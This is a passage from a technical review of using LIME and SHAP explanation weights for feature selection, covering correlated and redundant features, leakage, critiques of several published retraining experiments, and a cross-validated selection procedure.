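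The earlier feature, whose average outputs in the four bins were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, has a mean absolute value of 0.20 with SHAP and 0.27 with LIME. SHAP therefore ranks it well above capital gain, while LIME ranks it below. A default LIME ranking of a table may thus overstate rare features that a SHAP ranking would understate. In text, absent words get no weight, so LIME's mean absolute weight also understates rare features, as it did with C.

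Range and top-three frequency are still useful checks on a LIME ranking, but neither should replace it. Range depends on the two most extreme estimates, so it grows with noise and with the number of predictions. It would also give B a score of zero, since B's weight never changes. Top-three frequency depends on how the user orders features within an explanation. As alternatives to sorting by weight alone, Goldwasser and Hooker mention sorting by the weight multiplied by the feature's observed value, or by the order in which the Lasso adds features to the surrogate.

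### Keeping several explanations instead of one average

If a classifier works differently for different groups, no single average describes it well, so some methods keep a separate explanation for each group. *MeLIME* (2020) describes two early ones. K-LIME divides the dataset into clusters and fits one surrogate to each, choosing the number of clusters that gives the highest R-squared. LIME-SUP divides the data with a decision tree instead.

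In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) reduce a large set of ordinary local explanations to a few. They treat each explanation as a small model that can also predict the classifier's output for other examples. A greedy search picks the explanations that together approximate the classifier's output for as many examples as possible, with a small average error. They tested the method on twelve datasets with several kinds of explanation, including LIME. For many of these problems, five explanations matched the classifier about as well as the full set of 500.

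On the Adult data, a single global linear model came within the allowed error for about 60% of people, fewer than the sets of local explanations did. But its average error on test data was lower than that of even the full set of local explanations.

To select features this way, a user could keep every feature with a large weight in at least one of the five explanations. C could then be kept even though its average weight is low. Seppäläinen and colleagues did not test this use, and the combined list may be longer than the user wants.

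Amoukou and Brunel replace LIME weights with R-LOCO, a method that trains one model with all the features and one without each feature in turn, then records how much worse each example's prediction becomes. It clusters examples with similar losses and averages the losses within each cluster. On their artificial function that switches between two formulas, R-LOCO found 97% of the features that mattered locally, compared with 53% for LIME. On a harder function with interactions, R-LOCO found 67%, compared with 44% for LIME.

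That advantage matters less when choosing one feature set for everybody, because a feature that LIME wrongly lists for one group may still matter to another. R-LOCO also requires training an extra model for every feature, or a hundred extra models for a table with a hundred columns.

Dropping signs can make such a method miss groups, as a counterexample from Amoukou and Brunel shows. The output is $x_2$ when $x_1$ is zero or more, and $-x_2$ when $x_1$ is negative. The feature $x_2$ has opposite effects in the two groups but the same squared loss, so clustering on squared losses cannot separate them. Adding the signed differences to the data used for clustering separates the groups.

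## Why the features a classifier uses may not be the ones worth keeping

Suppose a team has a global ranking that is faithful and stable. It knows which features the trained classifier relies on most, but feature selection asks a different question. If $v(S)$ is the performance on new data of a classifier trained only on the features in the set $S$, the goal is to find

$$\underset{|S|=k}{\arg\max}\; v(S),$$

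the best set of $k$ features. A LIME ranking scores single features instead of sets. It also describes one classifier that already exists, and LIME computes it without the true labels.

LIME's loss compares the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's, not with the true labels, so the weights don't depend on whether the classifier was right. Take two yes-or-no features, A and B, each of which is yes for half of the examples. The true probability of the class is 0.6 when A is yes and 0.4 when A is no, and B makes no difference. An overfitted classifier outputs 0.5, plus 0.1 for each yes and minus 0.1 for each no. Both features have a mean absolute LIME weight of 0.2, but removing A's effect from the outputs would raise the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities by 0.01, while removing B's effect would lower it by 0.01. Explaining held-out examples doesn't fix this, because the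 classifier uses B the same way on them.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, examined a similar problem with Shapley values, the game-theory scores behind SHAP. Calculating them requires the classifier's average output when only some features are known. The interventional method fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, which makes the scores true to the model, while the observational method uses values that fit the known ones, which makes the scores true to the data.

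Chen and colleagues illustrated the difference with a linear model that predicted death within five years, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The interventional method gave BMI no credit, while the observational method gave it some because BMI is correlated with features that the model used.

With its default settings for tabular data, LIME is true to the model in the sense that it gives a weight near zero to a column that the classifier ignores.

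In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a Lasso and ranked the genes by mean absolute Shapley value. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes at each position in the list than the interventional one, though both beat a random order. A Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. If it picks the wrong one, the interventional ranking, which is true to the model, gives the right one little or no credit.

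The interventional ranking also improved when Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. It then did about as well as the observational ranking had with the Lasso. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours. LIME might benefit from the same change, but they did not test it.

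Spreading credit suits a biologist who wants to find every gene involved. It can hurt somebody who wants a small set of features.

### Redundant features

Suppose an additive classifier uses four features. The first two are identical copies with weights of 0.20 each, the third has a weight of 0.25, and the fourth has a weight of 0.18. A new classifier with only one of the copies could give it their combined weight of 0.40. The table compares the highest-ranked features with the best choice of features, counting the copied signal once.

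| Features kept | Top of the ranking | Weight carried | Best choice | Weight carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third | 0.25 | One copy | 0.40 |
| 2 | Third, one copy | 0.65 | Third, one copy | 0.65 |
| 3 | Third, both copies | 0.65 | Third, one copy, fourth | 0.83 |

A user who keeps only one feature misses the strongest signal, and a user who keeps three includes a redundant second copy instead of the fourth feature.

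Whether the credit splits like this depends on the classifier. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) generated data in which one feature determined the label and a second was correlated with it. When the correlation was 1, a random forest's built-in importance scores were 0.49 and 0.51, while a single decision tree's were 1.0 and 0.0. Both classifiers were 100% accurate. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore use the same features very differently, although these scores are not LIME weights. If the classifier in the table had used only one copy, the weights would have been 0.40, 0, 0.25 and 0.18, and the ranking would have been right at every size.

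Correlated features are not always redundant, however. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity with independent errors, and their readings have a correlation of 0.8. One reading accounts for 80% of the variance in the quantity, and the average of both accounts for 89%, so the second may be worth keeping. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes removing the lower-ranked feature of each highly correlated pair from a SHAP ranking, but only outside the top ten, because removing a top-ten feature often reduced performance.

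LIME weights can also overstate the importance of near-copies. A linear classifier might give two of them coefficients of 3 and −2. On real examples they rise and fall together, so their combined effect is that of a single feature with a coefficient of about 1. LIME changes them separately, so both get large weights. Both then rank above an independent feature with the same spread and a coefficient of 1.5, even though that feature has a larger effect than the two combined.

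#### When the best single feature is not in the best pair

Correlation can even make features that don't affect the outcome rank as the most important. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome that was the sum of two features plus noise. Those two features had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Three other features did not affect the outcome but had a correlation of 0.8 with both of the first two and with one another. On average over 1,000 runs, a random forest's built-in importance was highest for those three.

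The correlations show why. The table shows how much of the variance in the sum of the two causes a linear regression could predict from different sets of features.

| Features available | Share predicted |
|---|---|
| One cause | 75% |
| One of the other three | 85% |
| Two of the other three | 95% |
| Both causes | 100% |

Each of the other three features is a proxy for both causes, so it predicts better than either cause alone. The best single feature to keep is therefore a proxy, as long as the correlations stay the same in new data. The best two features to keep are the causes, so no single ranking gives the best choice at both sizes.

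### A simulation with strongly correlated features

Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) tested LIME on correlated features in *Local MDI+*. In each of 50 runs, they generated 250 samples with 100 features. Fifty of the features were equally correlated with one another, at a level that ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 between settings, and the other 50 were independent noise. The outcome, which was a number instead of a class, depended on six of the correlated features, and these accounted for only 10% of its variance.

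Liang and colleagues ranked the features in each explanation of a random forest, then averaged the ranks within each group. Under strong correlation, LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI (which scores features from the forest's own splits) all ranked the independent noise above the six signal features. Only the paper's own method, LMDI+, ranked the signal features first at every level of correlation.

At a correlation of 0.99, confusing the six signal features with the 44 others in their group would do little harm, because any of the 50 predicts almost equally well. Ranking unrelated noise above the signal features is much worse, because noise can't replace them.

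The simulation followed an earlier one by Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*. They found that correlated features compete for the same splits, and that the forest makes more of its splits on independent noise as the correlation rises. Correlated features also share credit, so each one gets less. If 50 near-copies equally share a total weight of 0.50, each has 0.01, and a noise feature with a weight of 0.015 ranks above all of them.

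LIME may therefore have described the forest correctly. TreeSHAP computes its scores from the trees themselves and made the same mistake, which suggests that the forest was the main cause.

TreeSHAP's ranking also depends on how strong the signal is. When Agarwal and colleagues raised the signal's share of the variance to 40%, TreeSHAP ranked the signal features above the independent noise at every correlation, although the gap was small. Permutation importance, computed on samples that each tree had not trained on, ranked the signal first at both strengths. They did not test LIME. LIME did better in Liang and colleagues' retraining test on twelve real datasets, where it came second of four methods on average.

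### Features that the classifier overfitted

A classifier can rely heavily on a feature that has no real connection to the label. In some datasets, Ayad and colleagues flipped each label with probability one half, which made the labels random. One decision tree trained on such data was 58% accurate. The tree's built-in importance scores were 0.0 for the feature that had determined the labels before the flipping and 1.0 for the other feature. A faithful LIME ranking of that tree's features would put this useless feature first.

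Overfitting is easy to miss in a ranking, because some feature always comes first. Accuracy close to chance on held-out data is a warning sign. Accuracy is less helpful when a classifier combines several useful features with a few overfitted ones, since the useful features can keep it high.

### Features that the classifier ignored

A useful feature may get no weight because the classifier gets the same information from another one. This does no harm while the other feature stays in the data. But suppose a clinic stops measuring waist circumference, and BMI would be a good substitute. A classifier that had relied on waist circumference might give BMI a weight near zero, and you could not distinguish BMI from noise by its LIME weights.

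Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, studied when a low SHAP score justifies dropping a feature. They constructed a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every example in the data. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the function on combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the outputs there can hide the dependence.

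Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. They proved that a feature with a small mean absolute SHAP value then has little effect on the function's output. The proof covers SHAP and KernelSHAP, not LIME. It also applies only to the existing classifier, so a new classifier might still learn something from the feature.

### Features that matter only in combination

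Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is yes, and each is yes half the time. Neither feature alone predicts the label better than chance, but the two together predict it perfectly. For a classifier that has learned this rule, LIME's default settings give each feature an absolute weight of 0.22 if the table has only these two columns. If the table has 20 such columns, the weight falls to 0.02 because the feature's effects nearly cancel, as they did for feature 1 in the earlier example.

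Choosing the features with the highest scores can give a poor set even when the scores divide credit fairly. Suppose two features improve performance by 0.20 together but by nothing separately, while a third adds 0.12 regardless of the others. Their Shapley values are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. A user who keeps the two highest-scoring features would choose the third and one of the pair, and gain 0.12 instead of the 0.20 available from keeping the pair.

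Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a case in which Shapley values can't rank the features because each of the $d$ features gets $1/d$ of the output, whatever the feature's value. This happens, for example, when the output is the product of independent features that each average zero.

### Leaked and spurious features

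A leaked feature contains information that won't be available when the classifier is in use. If a bank predicts which borrowers will default, the number of debt-collection letters is a leaked feature, because the bank sends them only after payments stop. A spurious feature predicts the label only because of how the data was collected, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup data.

Such features rank high because they predict well in the data at hand. Adding the labels to the score doesn't help, and neither does testing the retrained classifier on held-out examples from the same source, because they predict well there too.

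Suppose a spurious feature matches the label in 90% of cases at one hospital and 10% at another, while a genuine feature matches it in 75% at both. A team with data from only the first hospital would keep the spurious feature and expect 90% accuracy, but would get 10% at the second hospital. Explanations of the classifier's predictions there would still show strong reliance on the spurious feature, since the classifier has not changed. Comparing its predictions with the second hospital's labels would reveal the problem.

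*Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) uses a similar reversal to test importance scores. After an adjustment, such as removing the part of the spurious feature that the genuine features could predict, the paper's own score rose where the spurious feature predicted the label and fell where the relationship reversed.

### Which objections also apply to SHAP

Replacing LIME with SHAP doesn't avoid most of these problems. Fryer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that the axioms behind Shapley values can work against feature selection. One axiom gives equal credit to features that contribute equally, so two copies of a feature can both score high even when a small set needs only one.

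A Shapley value averages what a feature adds to every possible subset of the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman object in *Feature Importance* (2023) that most of those subsets make poor models, so the average may be a poor guide to what the feature would add to a good one. A similar objection applies to LIME, because its default weights for tables average over samples in which most of the other columns have changed, rather than over subsets of features.

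*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features, which undermines their use in feature selection. The observational version of SHAP does this when an irrelevant feature is correlated with a useful one. Default LIME does not credit the irrelevant feature if the classifier ignores it.

Using the labels helps with some of these problems. LOCO, the leave-one-out measure on which Amoukou and Brunel built R-LOCO, compares models trained with and without each feature:

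$$\Psi_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(f_0(X),Y)-V(f_{-j}(X),Y)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the true label, $V$ scores a prediction against it, $f_0$ is the best model with all the features $X$, and $f_{-j}$ is the best model without feature $j$. This measure is much closer to what feature selection needs to know. But if two features are identical copies, removing either one does not make predictions worse, so both get a score of zero. A user who dropped both would lose the whole signal they carry. Grouping correlated features before scoring them avoids this.

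### When reliance is the right thing to measure

These objections apply only when a program keeps the top-ranked features automatically. When a person who knows the subject reads the explanations to find leaked or spurious features, the weights should show what the classifier relies on, including features it should not use. The crowd workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' word-removal experiment used LIME this way.

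Chen and colleagues provide some support for this from a related task. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features in two ways, and replaced up to ten of them with average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default far more than following the observational ranking, which gives credit to correlated features even if the model barely uses them. Like these applicants, an auditor needs to know which features the model relies on. If a classifier relies on a leaked column, an observational score may spread the credit over harmless columns that are correlated with it.

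The observational scores can show an auditor that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, such as ethnicity, that its developers left out. LIME can't, because it gives no weight to a feature that is not in the model.

Reading explanations also works only if the reader can recognize a bad feature. Most people would question the word "Posting", but few would question a laboratory code without knowing how the hospital assigned it. And explanations don't reveal useful features that the classifier ignored, which it may have done while it had a leaked feature to use. After removing the leaked feature, the team therefore needs to retrain the classifier and run LIME again before ranking the rest.

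## Results from retraining on features chosen with LIME

Testing whether LIME picks features worth keeping requires training a new classifier on them and measuring how well it does on new data. Several research teams have tried this or something close to it, usually with encouraging results, but in most of their experiments something other than LIME's ranking could explain the result.

### The remove-and-retrain test

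Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced the remove-and-retrain test in 2019 to compare explanation methods for neural networks. The test removes the features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how far its performance falls. A larger fall counts as evidence of a better ranking. The reverse version keeps the top features and removes the others, so a better ranking should give a smaller fall. This version matters more for feature selection because it measures the performance of a classifier trained only on the chosen features.

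In the deletion check described earlier, the output may change only because the classifier handles unfamiliar rows badly. Retraining avoids this problem because the new classifier is trained only on rows without the removed features. If it does worse, the likely reason is that the remaining features contain less information about the label.

Retraining produces a different classifier from the one LIME explained, so a faithful explanation can fail the removal test when features are redundant. Suppose a table contains feature A, an exact copy of A, and a weaker feature B. A classifier can reach 90% accuracy with A and B, 85% with A alone and 70% with B alone. The original classifier uses A and B and ignores the copy, and LIME correctly ranks A first. Removing A and retraining leaves accuracy at 90%, because the new classifier uses the copy instead. Removing B lowers accuracy to 85%, so a ranking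 that wrongly put B first would score better on this test than the correct one. Retraining on only the top-ranked feature would give the correct ranking the better score, since A alone gives 85% and B alone gives 70%.

Salih (2025), in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, found the same effect with SHAP. He repeatedly removed the top-ranked feature, retrained the model and ranked the remaining features again, until few were left. In a linear regression predicting wine quality, alcohol ranked first, but removing it lowered R-squared only from 0.292 to 0.264. Density then ranked first, and removing it too lowered R-squared to 0.145. Alcohol is less dense than water, so a wine's density partly indicates its alcohol content, and the model lost much of this shared information only when both features were removed.

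On simulated data with 20 features, a logistic regression had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.79. The score stayed the same after Salih removed the top feature and then the next one, and fell to 0.75 after the third removal. This is probably because the scikit-learn function that generated the data adds two redundant features by default, each an exact linear combination of the informative ones. A linear model can then lose two features from the combined group of informative and redundant features without losing information.

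Sometimes the score rises after a feature is removed. Salih also used a sample of 24,000 people, half of them with diabetes. When he removed the record of past strokes from a model with only a few features left, F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.67. The model may not have improved, because labeling everyone as diabetic would also give an F1 of 0.67 on this sample.

### Words removed by crowd workers

The 2016 article that introduced LIME included a retraining experiment in which people chose the features. Ribeiro and colleagues started with a support vector machine that used words such as "Posting" to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. To test it on text from elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages for each class. For reference, they trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand.

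| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that carried over to them. The cleaned version did much better there but worse on the newsgroup posts. Choosing between the two sets of words by accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts would therefore have favored the original set, even though it did worse on the web pages.

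Ten crowd workers, who were not machine learning experts, then tried to improve the original classifier. Each saw LIME explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation, and marked words to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without each worker's words and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers. This second round produced 50 classifiers and a third produced 250, with no worker seeing the web pages in any round.

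Average accuracy on the web pages rose as the workers removed words, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the posts than when they were chosen at random. But workers also removed more words with submodular pick, about 200 on average against 157, so part of its advantage may come from the extra deletions. A round took a worker only 3.6 minutes on average. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, and 174 of the 200 words were each chosen by at least half of them.

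This is good evidence that LIME can help people improve a classifier, but it doesn't test automatic feature selection. The workers knew that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, but a program that kept the words with the largest LIME weights would probably have kept it.

The experiment also doesn't show that the workers needed LIME, because no group saw a list that takes less computation to produce, such as the words most strongly associated with each class in the training posts. That list would probably have included "Posting" too, since the word occurred almost only in atheist posts.

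### Twelve datasets, with different features kept in each row

Liang and colleagues ran an automatic version of the test on six classification and six regression datasets with 15 to 81 features. They trained a random forest on two thirds of the rows and used each explanation method to rank the features separately for every row. In each training row, they kept the top-ranked features and replaced the others with the column averages. They then trained a new forest on the altered rows and tested it on unaltered ones. Because LIME was slow, they used at most 2,000 rows from each dataset.

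The table gives each method's average rank across the twelve datasets, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| Features kept | LMDI+ (the paper's own method) | LIME | TreeSHAP | Local MDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 3.75 |
| 20% | 1.17 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 3.83 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 2.42 | 2.83 | 3.75 |
| 40% | 1.08 | 2.33 | 3.08 | 3.50 |

LIME came second at every size. It stayed ahead of TreeSHAP with gradient boosting, but not with a forest of 10 trees instead of 100. With the smaller forest, TreeSHAP had an average rank of 2.17 and LIME 2.42 when 10% of the features remained. Average ranks don't show how large the differences in performance were. The comparison also didn't include random features or a simple selector such as permutation importance, so it can't show whether LIME was worth the computation.

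Masking values row by row, unlike dropping columns, can leave every feature in the training data. If each row keeps two of 20 features, different rows can keep different pairs, so the new forest may learn from all 20. A team that wants to stop collecting 18 of them would therefore learn little from the forest's score.

Another difficulty is that the test rows keep all their values, while the training rows consist mostly of averages. The new forest therefore again faces unfamiliar inputs, which retraining was supposed to prevent. Liang and colleagues' results on the full datasets, where they left LIME out, suggest that this matters. On wave energy data, with 10% of the features kept, R-squared was 0.72 for LMDI+, −0.19 for TreeSHAP and −0.96 for Local MDI. A model that always predicts the average scores about 0, so the forest trained on Local MDI's choices did far worse than that. The mismatch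 between training and test rows could explain such a low score, which a lack of useful features hardly would. Methods that pick similar features for every row should suffer less from the mismatch, which may account for part of LMDI+'s lead.

#### Agreement between refits

Liang and colleagues also trained five forests that differed only in their random seed. For each row, they counted how many different features a method placed in the top 10% across the five forests. With 50 features, the top 10% contains five, so the count ranges from 5, if the top features are the same for every forest, to 25, if no feature appears twice.

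LIME was less consistent than TreeSHAP. Its average rank for consistency was 2.92 with random forests and 2.75 with gradient boosting, compared with 2.42 and 2.25 for TreeSHAP. The published ranks for LIME are identical to two decimals under four different forest settings, so some of them may be copying errors. Part of the gap between the methods probably arises because LIME's results vary with the random seed, as with the CIES scores earlier.

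LIME is also slower than TreeSHAP for tree models. On the dataset with 81 features, LIME took 0.24 seconds per row and TreeSHAP took 0.009 seconds, using a forest of 100 trees with at least five samples in each leaf.

### A small set that nearly matched the full one

Applied studies come closer to the usual practice of averaging LIME weights and dropping columns. To show that LIME's ranking helped, such a study must compare it with a simpler method and keep the test data out of the selection. The depression study by Estevez and colleagues came close to meeting these requirements. In that study, the features chosen with LIME helped the neural network but not the random forest.

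Yu, Dong and colleagues (*HMD-AMP*, 2021) made a much larger cut, from 1,280 features to 48. They classified peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, in two steps. The first predicted whether a peptide kills microbes or other targets, and the second predicted which of 11 kinds of target it works against, such as viruses or fungi. A language model trained on 250 million protein sequences represented each peptide as 1,280 features. They then trained a deep forest, which stacks layers of random forests, on 18,514 antimicrobial peptides and 8,534 others.

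To speed up training, the researchers averaged each feature's signed LIME weights and retrained the classifier on the 48 features with the highest averages. They measured performance with five-fold cross-validation.

| Task | Measure | 1,280 features | 48 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial or not | Accuracy | 0.956 | 0.951 |
| Antimicrobial or not | F1 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| Which targets | Accuracy | 0.958 | 0.915 |
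| Which targets | Precision | 0.887 | 0.806 |
| Which targets | Recall | 0.812 | 0.744 |

Performance on the first task barely fell, but the error rate on the second roughly doubled, from 4.2% to 8.5%, possibly because some targets are very rare. Only 31 to 41 peptides work against each of the three rarest, so features that matter only for those targets contribute little to an average over many predictions. But precision and recall count all 11 targets equally.

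Yu and colleagues write that the smaller model still beat three earlier methods on both tasks. But on the first task, their own figures show that it did not beat one of the three, a neural network with an accuracy of 0.956.

The good result on the first task may have little to do with LIME. All 1,280 features come from one network's summary of the same sequence, so they probably overlap heavily, and 48 chosen at random might have done almost as well. LIME's selection may even have been close to random. With its default binning, positive and negative weights cancel in a signed average, leaving a ranking that is mostly noise. Yu and colleagues don't state whether they used binning, and they didn't compare the 48 features with any other set of 48.

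They also present a single list of 48 features instead of one list for each cross-validation fold. If they ran LIME once on a classifier trained on all the data, the test folds influenced which features they kept.

### Scores from the best of many sets

The influence of test data is a bigger danger in gene expression data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in a small number of tissue samples. Phan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BOLIMES*, used LIME to select genes in 14 such datasets, with 53 to 575 samples and 11,950 to 54,675 genes each. Their method has three steps:

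1. Boruta, an existing method that compares each feature with shuffled copies, removes most of the genes. Between 28 and 640 remained.
2. LIME ranks the remaining genes.
3. The method trains a classifier on the top 10 genes, then the top 11, and so on up to all of them, and keeps the set with the highest accuracy.

Phan and colleagues repeated this with four types of classifier. They compared BOLIMES with gene rankings from a support vector machine, a random forest and a decision tree. Genes from BOLIMES gave the highest accuracy in 50 of the 56 combinations of dataset and classifier. On the first dataset, for example, a support vector machine reached 95.5% with 107 genes from BOLIMES and at most 89.0% with 85 genes from the other rankings.

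This result does not show that LIME's ranking helped. The last set in the search contains every gene that Boruta kept, so BOLIMES cannot score lower than Boruta alone on the same test samples. The same would be true if the search used Boruta's genes in random order. Phan and colleagues do not report scores for Boruta alone or for a random order. In some cases, BOLIMES removed few genes. With gradient boosting on the first dataset, it kept 468 of Boruta's 545.

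Reporting the best of many scores also inflates the result. Suppose every set size had a true accuracy of 90%. On 66 test samples, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent tries would average about 97%. The search on the first dataset covered 536 sizes. Neighboring sizes share most of their genes, so this amounts to far fewer independent tries, but the highest score is still likely to be too high. Phan and colleagues do not describe a second test set kept out of the search.

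BOLIMES and the other rankings also appear to be scored on different test samples. The first dataset has 327 samples, and BOLIMES's 95.5% matches 63 correct out of 66, about a fifth of the data. The accuracies for the other rankings match fractions of all 327, such as 281 correct for 85.9%. If so, the BOLIMES scores are much noisier, and choosing the best of them inflates the reported accuracy more.

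Finally, the published algorithm runs Boruta on the whole dataset, so the labels of the test samples may have helped choose the genes. One of the smallest datasets has 22,215 genes and 53 samples. Even if none of those genes were related to a yes-or-no label, the best one would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with it by chance. If the test samples are included in the selection, this chance correlation holds among them too and raises the measured accuracy. BOLIMES scored 100% on this dataset with all four classifiers, probably on 11 test samples.

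### Two experiments that kept every column

In *LimeOut* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020), the gain in accuracy came from combining classifiers, and the final classifier still used all the features. The method is meant to make classifiers rely less on sensitive features such as sex and race. People decide which features are sensitive, and the method uses LIME to check whether any of them are among the ten most important overall. If at least two are, it trains a separate classifier leaving out each one, plus another leaving out all of them, and averages the predicted probabilities.

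They tested this on the Adult census data and the German credit data. In each case in the table, LIME flagged three sensitive features.

| Data and classifier | All features | Without the flagged features | Average of four classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 82.65% | 81.97% | 84.18% |
| Adult, random forest | 83.49% | 81.6% | 83.86% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.67% | 69% | 74.67% |

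Dropping all three features lowered accuracy every time. In the German credit data, where 70% of applicants are good risks, the classifier without the flagged features was no more accurate than approving everybody. Averaging the four classifiers restored the accuracy, but each sensitive feature was still an input to two of the four, so a bank using this method would still have to collect all of these features.

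The averaging reduced reliance on those features, as measured by LIME. In the logistic regression on Adult, the total weight for sex fell from 1.80 to 0.48. But these totals appear to be sums of signed weights, so the drop could also come from positive and negative weights cancelling out.

The gain on Adult may come from averaging alone, because Bhargava and colleagues did not test an average of four classifiers trained on all the features. LIME added little in any case, since a team that knows which features are sensitive can drop them without it. With a random forest on the German data, only one sensitive feature was in LIME's top ten, so the method made no change, even though dropping that feature would have raised accuracy.

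Nakano and Liu (2024), in *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts*, compared columns chosen by LIME with random columns but did not retrain the model. They predicted yearly changes in countries' happiness scores, economic freedom and populations. For each test row, they kept the columns LIME picked (three in the happiness data, ten in the other two datasets) and set all the other values to zero. LIME's columns gave a higher R-squared than the same number of random columns on all three datasets. For population, the average difference was 0.49.

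This is a deletion test, like the earlier faithfulness tests, and LIME could pick different columns for each row. The test therefore doesn't show how a model trained on one reduced set of columns would perform.

The zeros may also have exaggerated LIME's advantage on the population data. Most columns in that dataset record levels, so zero can mean a country with no land or a life expectancy of zero. The columns in the other two datasets record year-to-year changes, so zero means no change. LIME picked land area in all 20 explanations that Nakano and Liu examined for the population data, while random selection would often have set it to zero. Part of LIME's advantage over random selection may therefore reflect how the model responds to impossible values.

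The table compares the designs and results of these experiments. A simple selector here means a method that takes little compute and picks the same number of features as LIME.

| Study | What the researchers did | Test data kept out of selection? | Simple selector compared? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | Retrained without words that people marked in LIME explanations | Yes | No | Accuracy on other text rose |
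| Liang and colleagues | Retrained on rows that each kept their own top features | Yes | No, only other explanation methods | LIME second of four |
| Estevez and colleagues | Retrained on the 15 features with the highest mean absolute weights | Yes | Yes, including random features | Helped a neural network, not a random forest |
| Yu and colleagues | Retrained on the 48 features with the highest signed averages | Not stated | No | Small loss on one task, twice the errors on the other |
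| Phan and colleagues | Retrained on the best-scoring set after Boruta and LIME | Apparently not | No, the other sets had different sizes | Highest accuracy in 50 of 56 cases, probably inflated |
| Bhargava and colleagues | Averaged classifiers that each lacked some sensitive features | Not stated | No | Accuracy held or rose, but every feature stayed in use |
| Nakano and Liu | Set unselected values to zero without retraining | No, LIME explained the test rows | Random columns only | Higher R-squared than random columns |

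## A procedure for selecting features with LIME and testing the choice

Few published experiments both kept test data out of feature selection and compared LIME with a simpler method that selected the same number of features. The nine steps below do both. As a running example, suppose a team has a table with 100 features and wants to keep about ten.

### 1. Set test data aside and repeat the selection in every fold

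The team divides its data into five or ten folds. For each fold, it selects features using only the other folds, trains a classifier on those folds with the selected features, and scores it on the fold it left out. The average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, not how good one list of features is, because the selected features usually differ somewhat from fold to fold. The team then runs the selection once more on all the data to get the final list.

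Selecting features once on all the data and cross-validating afterwards can make useless features look predictive. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed this with 62 colon tissue samples and 2,000 genes. They shuffled the labels 20 times, so that no gene could predict them, and selected genes using all the samples. When they cross-validated a support vector machine on 128 selected genes, its average error was close to zero. Repeating the selection inside each fold raised the error to between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would give. With the real labels and another classifier, selecting on all the samples gave an error of 6.5% for three genes, while selecting inside each fold gave about 15% for sets of more than seven.

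*Very Important Pool (VIP) genes* describes a milder bias that arises when researchers build several feature sets from training data and then use the validation data to pick the best one. To avoid it, the team should choose the number of features and LIME's settings using a further split inside the training folds.

The number of folds is a convention. Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten folds over leaving out one sample at a time, because the latter gives a more variable estimate. Rows from the same person should stay in the same fold.

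The team can check this step by shuffling the labels and running the whole procedure. If accuracy is clearly better than guessing, information from the test rows is leaking into the selection.

### 2. Group redundant features

Nearly identical features can all rank too low or take several places in the final set. The simplest remedy is to group features whose correlation exceeds some threshold and keep one from each group, such as the cheapest to collect.

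A common correlation threshold is 0.8, but this is only a convention. Lee and Miyamoto (2025), in *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features*, arrived at it by testing removals. They used 18 features to predict the band gaps of 270 compounds. A band gap affects how a material conducts electricity. Starting with the most correlated pair, they refitted the model without each of the two features in turn. If leaving one out significantly raised the error, they kept it and dropped the other. If neither did, they dropped the one less correlated with the outcome. They stopped when another removal would have made the predictions worse, which left 11 features.

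Pairwise correlations can miss a feature that several others predict jointly. The variance inflation factor detects such features. It equals $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variance that a linear regression on all the other features explains. A factor of 10, a conventional limit, means that the other features explain 90% of the variance. All 11 of Lee and Miyamoto's remaining features had factors below 10.

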